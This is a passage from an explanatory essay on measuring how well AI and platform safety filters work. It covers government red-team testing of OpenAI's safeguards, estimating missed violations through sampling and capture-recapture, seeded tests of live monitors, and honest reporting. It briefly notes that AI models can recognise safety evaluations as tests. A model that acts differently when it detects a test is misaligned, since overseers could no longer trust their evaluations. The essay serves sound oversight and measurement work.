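Outsiders can learn more from testing safeguards than from reading policies. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI later said that the testers could use unreleased versions of the safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests, have particular safeguards switched off, and read the reasoning of the program monitoring conversations. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the company changed some of its systems in response.

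Switching off one safeguard at a time is especially useful. If an attack fails with a filter on and succeeds with it off, the filter stopped it. If the attack fails both times, something else stopped it, and the company shouldn't credit the filter. A user who gets a refusal can't tell these cases apart, and neither can an auditor who sees only a count of refusals.

With this kind of access, testers can show that the filter stopped a specific attack under test conditions, but no staged test can measure how much harm the filter prevents in real use. The public account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the cooperation had gone well.

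### From a detection rate to a claim of lower risk

Without a measurable standard for safeguards, a test result can gradually turn into a much larger claim. In this invented example, each person who repeats the result adds an assumption:

| Where it appears | Wording | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | "The classifier flagged 95% of our fraud prompts." | Nothing beyond the test |
| System card | "Our safeguards stop 95% of fraud requests." | Every flag leads to a block, and real requests resemble the test |
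| Risk assessment | "Our safeguards reduce the risk of fraud by 95%." | People who are blocked give up |
| Press release | "We prevent 95% of AI fraud." | The result holds for other companies' chatbots too |

In the earlier calculation, the company blocked 60% of the genuine attempts it flagged, and half of the people it blocked succeeded later. On those figures, a classifier that caught 95% of attempts would prevent 28.5% of the potential harm (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5). The test result would still be correct, but the risk assessment would overstate the benefit more than threefold if it used 95% as the share of harm prevented.

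Microsoft writes that its search engine, Bing, tracks precision, recall and other accuracy measures for its filters "to help monitor the interventions' effectiveness". Tracking these measures is good practice, and human reviewers oversee them. They show how well the filters follow Bing's policies, but not whether users came to less harm because the filters sent them to a different topic or to ordinary search results.

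Regulators can penalise companies that overstate what their products can do. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the complaint, the scanners missed some weapons and set off alarms for items such as laptops and water bottles. In one school, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it.

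Evolv settled without paying a fine. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about how well its products detect weapons, and gave some of its school customers the chance to cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not about whether its system was useful.

A scanner that misses some knives may still make a school safer, because it may find other weapons or discourage students from bringing them. But Evolv's claim was about detection, which anyone can test by carrying a knife through the scanner. The FTC would have had a much harder time disproving a vaguer promise to prevent violence, since a student who leaves a knife at home because of the scanner never sets off an alarm.

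## How to measure and report prevention

The FTC's case against Evolv concerned claims that, in the regulator's view, the company couldn't back up. A company can avoid this mistake by using each verb only when it has the evidence for it. These sentences describe an invented month at the chatbot company:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We flagged 50,000 conversations as possible fraud." | The classifier's log, with its version and threshold. To drop the word "possible", the company also needs human labels for a random sample of the flags |
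| "We warned 4,000 people." | A record that the message appeared on each person's screen, and a way to count people instead of messages |
| "We blocked 18,000 fraudulent conversations." | A log showing that the reply never reached the user, and human labels for a random sample of the blocks |
| "We prevented an estimated 500 losses." | A comparison with similar people who lacked the safeguard, ideally chosen at random, with losses measured in both groups and a range around the estimate |

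Only the last sentence needs a counterfactual, and a holdback could supply it. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how often people in each group of an experiment see a given kind of content. An experiment like this could support the sentence "we reduced views of violating content by a tenth". That is a stronger claim than any count of removals, though it is about views rather than harm.

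### Fields that keep the stages apart

A log can support these sentences only if each stage has its own field. For the man who wanted fake bank messages, the record might contain:

| Field | Example | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detector result | Fraud, score 0.81, classifier version 12 | Comparing flags from different versions |
| Enforcement setting | Detect-only | Counting a match as a block |
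| Action taken | Reply delivered, account banned later | Assuming that the setting worked as intended |
| Time from event to action | 26 hours | Counting a late ban as a block |
| User's next step | Reworded the request after nine minutes | Assuming that he gave up |
| Later outcome | Unknown | Treating no news as no harm |
| Person or account | Account linked to two others | Counting one man as three |

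The setting and the action need separate fields because a filter set to block can still fail. The outcome field needs an "unknown" option, distinct from "no harm". Staff must be able to update the outcome later, since a bank may take months to confirm a fraud.

Uber's guardrail already records several of these, including the final outcome. Pal and colleagues don't list the user's next step, but a company can often find it in later requests from the same account.

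### Sampling unflagged traffic

The log still says nothing about violations that the classifier missed. Reviewers can't read every unflagged conversation, but they can read a random sample. Suppose the classifier made 30,000 true detections in a month and left 100 million conversations unflagged. Reviewers read 50,000 of the unflagged ones and find five violations:

Estimated misses = 5 ÷ 50,000 × 100 million = 10,000

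Recall = 30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 10,000) = 75%

Another sample of the same size could easily have contained two violations or ten. The 95% range for the misses therefore runs from roughly 3,200 to 23,300, and recall could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. Larger samples would narrow the range if they found violations at the same rate:

| Conversations sampled | Violations found | 95% range for misses | Range for recall |
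|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 5 | 3,200–23,300 | 56–90% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 6,100–15,400 | 66–83% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 8,100–12,200 | 71–79% |

The company may have missed cases even if reviewers find none. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that a behaviour has to occur in about three of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. By the same reasoning, reviewers could easily find no misses in a sample of 50,000 even if there were 6,000 in total.

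Samples of this size are practical for a large AI company. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, which used about 200,000 or more real conversations per model to estimate how often its models misbehaved. Smaller samples are common in other fields and produce less precise estimates. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of software that connects AI models to outside tools, a reviewer checked 120 files in which a security scanner had found nothing. Two had real problems, so the scanner's estimated miss rate was 1.7%, with an uncertainty range of 0.5% to 5.9%.

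Reviewers don't have to examine flagged and unflagged traffic in equal detail. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for pregnant victims. It asked eight questions about every report that a keyword search had flagged, but only one about a random tenth of the rest. Checking all the unflagged reports would have taken ten times as much work as checking the sample, which was just as good for estimating recall.

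The sample must come from all the traffic the claim covers. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compared security problems on a list of popular websites with those in a much broader archive of the web. Sampling from the popular sites understated the problems by about 30%, however large the sample. A chatbot company would risk the same error if it sampled only its consumer app and made a claim about all its customers.

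### Errors by the people or models that label the sample

AI models now do much of the labelling, and even a very accurate one can distort the estimate when violations are rare. If a model wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless conversations as fraud, it would produce about five false positives in a sample of 50,000, as many as the real violations in the example. The company would then estimate 20,000 misses instead of 10,000. People should therefore check every conversation the model flags, which is easy when there are only ten.

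Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this problem. The company has estimated the prevalence of several kinds of violation every day for more than a year, using a language model to label the samples. If the labelling model's error rates are known, the company can correct the result:

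True prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the model measures a prevalence of 0.19%, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content. The true prevalence is then about 0.1%, so the uncorrected figure is almost twice the true one. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when the false positive rate becomes large enough to matter. To track the error rates, people label a random part of each sample, and experts maintain a "golden set" of examples with agreed answers, which *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes in detail.

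The correction can't make up for a model that misses most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that looked for faults in live conversations with agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. If such a judge reported faults in 10% of conversations, the true figure could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raised. In one set of conversations the judge reported no faults at all, so there was nothing to correct.

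Pinterest also saves labour by sampling more of the content that many people see or that its safety models score as risky. It then weights the results to correct for this oversampling, much as Stripe does with payments. For three types of violation, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size chosen by views alone.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

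Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two detectors. Biologists developed it to count wild animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turned up in a second catch. Suppose a platform's classifier finds 600 violating posts and users report 200, of which 120 are the same posts. The classifier found 60% of the posts that users reported. If it also found 60% of all violating posts, there must be 1,000:

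Estimated total = 600 × 200 ÷ 120 = 1,000

Together the two detectors found 680 different posts (600 + 200 − 120), so neither found the other 320.

The estimate assumes that a post the classifier catches is no more likely than any other to attract a user's report. This is often untrue, because an obvious scam is easy for both to notice. Here the same counts come from 1,500 violating posts, of which 500 are obvious and 1,000 are subtle:

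| | Actual number | Found by classifier | Reported by users | Found by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 500 | 450 | 120 | 108 |
| Subtle | 1,000 | 150 | 80 | 12 |
| Total | 1,500 | 600 | 200 | 120 |

The formula estimates 1,000 posts when there are 1,500, which implies that both detectors missed 320 posts when they actually missed 820. The obvious posts inflate the overlap between the detectors, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right totals, 500 and 1,000, but a platform would need a consistent way to identify the subtle posts.

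The error can be large. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), two researchers used the overlap between search engines in 1998 to estimate the size of the web, and warned that their figure was a minimum. A later analysis of the same data allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, and its estimate was about two and a half times as high.

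Enforcement can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the classifier removes posts before anyone sees them, users can't report them, so the overlap shrinks and the estimated total becomes too high. A platform can avoid this by running the classifier on every reported post afterwards and comparing only posts that users had a chance to see. It also has to confirm that the posts are violations and record both detectors' results, because crediting each post only to the detector that found it first hides which posts both found.

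A random sample makes a better second detector than users' reports, because random selection doesn't favour obvious cases. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) found in simulations that combining a sample of 300 people with existing case records gave estimates that varied about 14% less than those from the sample alone. A random sample is also easier for a chatbot company to get, because the company can't expect fraudsters to report themselves.

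### Seeded tests on live systems

In a seeded test, the company sends known violations through its live system from accounts it controls and checks what happens to them. Unlike a test before launch, this can reveal that somebody has left a filter in detect-only mode or that alerts are going to an inbox nobody reads. The company should use harmless stand-ins, such as bank details that belong to nobody, and leave the test items out of its published counts.

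*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known violations are enough to estimate recall to within about 8.5 percentage points if true recall is around 85%. When violations are rare, collecting 100 real ones may be the hardest part. Testers can write their own, but the recall estimate then applies only to attacks like the ones they thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models can generally recognise ordinary safety evaluations as tests. Test violations adapted from past cases, with the personal details changed, should be harder to recognise.

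Seeds can also test whether a company would notice a new kind of attack. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) mixed known types of attack into ordinary traffic, raising their share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. It also ran the monitor on traffic with no attacks, and the monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs. Without those runs, readers could credit the monitor with noticing an attack when it might have raised the alarm anyway.

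A company should repeat seeded tests regularly and after every change to the filter, and report how many seeds it flagged, how many it blocked and how long each step took. Some seeds should be new each time, so that engineers don't gradually tune the filter to the test.

### Reporting delays and changes of definition

Delays are meaningful only if readers know when timing began. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the median time from detection to final action for 13 types of violation on Snapchat in the second half of 2025. It was one minute for sexual content and seven minutes for drugs. These figures exclude the time before detection, so they are compatible with the average delay of 136 days that Truong and colleagues found for illegal content on Snapchat in 2024.

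TSPA calls the time from a user's report to a decision "response time", and the time from upload to a decision "time to action". It considers time to action more useful for judging potential harm. Companies should publish both, along with the delay for the slowest 5% of cases, because the median can be one minute even if thousands of posts stay up for weeks. For a chatbot, the most useful figure may be the share of violations that the company stopped before the user saw the reply.

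A change in measurement can look like a change in safety. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Beside the figures, Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training, as it had the quarter before. It also discloses a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. These notes help, but readers still can't tell how much of the rise was real.

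Labelling the same sample under the old and new methods would settle this, as it would for Meta's hate speech rules. Pinterest does something similar internally. When it replaces the model that helps choose its samples, it checks that the old and new versions give consistent estimates. It also saves the version of the policy, instructions and model behind every figure. Meta also says in its report that it will start using AI to measure prevalence, which is another good reason for such a comparison.

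Small changes in definition matter most for rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. A new definition that lowered the estimate to 0.12% would reduce the count by 210,000 without making anyone safer. OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable, but didn't give a range for the estimate.

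OpenAI also reported that a model update led to an estimated 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for such conversations. Judging responses against a standard is much more informative than counting crisis messages, but it measures only the model's behaviour and doesn't show what happened to the users.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Sampling unflagged traffic is intrusive, because reviewers would read 49,995 harmless conversations to find five violations. An AI model could do most of the reading. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would read only about 55, and the company could use seeds to estimate what the model missed. Anthropic has built a tool that works partly this way. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool summarises patterns across millions of conversations without people reading the originals. The published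 results exclude business customers, so they couldn't support a claim about all of Anthropic's traffic.

Business customers often have stricter privacy requirements, and AI companies treat them differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across related conversations but shows OpenAI staff only the category and severity of each alert.

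OpenAI's approach protects privacy better, but staff who see only "fraud, high severity" can't tell whether the alert was correct, so they can count alerts but not measure precision. The customers still have the conversations, so they could label a random sample and send back only the totals.

Publishing details might also help attackers. At an event reported by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, someone asked Snap whether notifying offenders of what it had caught would help them avoid detection next time. Snap replied that the notices were partly meant for people who hadn't realised their content was illegal. A company-wide recall figure reveals much less than a notice about a particular post, but attackers could use a low figure for one type of fraud to decide where to try. The company could give detailed figures to its auditor, publish broader ones, and keep its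 thresholds and seeds secret.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can study its method but can't tell how common the violations are. Snap publishes the share of views that go to rule-breaking content in each of its 13 categories, so it evidently considers the risk of disclosure acceptable.

The objection about rare, grave harms is harder to answer. If one conversation in ten million gave serious help to someone planning an attack, there would be ten among 100 million, and a sample of 50,000 would have only a one in 200 chance of including any. Sampling more of the conversations that the classifier rated as suspicious helps, but not with attacks it rated as harmless.

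Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 missed frauds were among the million conversations that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who read 25,000 of that million would find about 200, enough for a good estimate. If they also read 25,000 of the other 99 million, they would probably find one or none, and even if they found none, that group could still contain nearly 12,000. For the rarest harms, a company has to rely on seeded tests and careful investigation of known cases, and should say that it doesn't know how many it missed.

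Finally, companies that report candidly may look worse than those that publish only flattering counts. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it had acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while the estimated share of fake accounts rose from 4% to 5%. If Meta had published only the account counts, it would have appeared to be making progress. When Meta published its first precision figures and reported higher prevalence of some violations, Social Media Today concluded that people were seeing more harmful content, although Meta attributed much of the increase to changes in labelling.

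Legal duties that apply to every company would reduce this disadvantage. Buyers can also help by treating an unpublished miss rate as unknown rather than low. A bank choosing between three chatbot suppliers could send each the same 200 new fraud prompts and compare the results, even if the suppliers publish nothing.

### Rewriting a dashboard headline

Suppose the chatbot company's dashboard announces, "50,000 fraud attacks prevented in November". With the evidence from the earlier examples, an accurate version would be:

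> In November our classifier flagged 50,000 conversations as possible fraud. Reviewers checked a random 1,000 of them and judged 60% to be fraudulent, which suggests about 30,000 in all. We blocked about 18,000 of these before the user saw a reply. The other 12,000 went through because some customers had set the filter to detect fraud without blocking it. We also checked 50,000 of the 100 million conversations that the classifier didn't flag and found five fraudulent ones, so we probably missed about 10,000 more (95% range: 3,200 to 23,300). One person may account for several conversations. We don't know how many of the people we blocked got help elsewhere, or how many would have succeeded in stealing money, so we can't say how much fraud we prevented. We lowered the classifier's threshold on November 1, so the number of flags isn't comparable with October's.

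A one-sentence summary on the dashboard could read, "We blocked about 18,000 of an estimated 40,000 fraudulent conversations." That is 45%, but given the uncertainty about the misses alone, the true share could be anywhere from 34% to 54%. The company would need a larger sample to tell whether a modest improvement in December was real.
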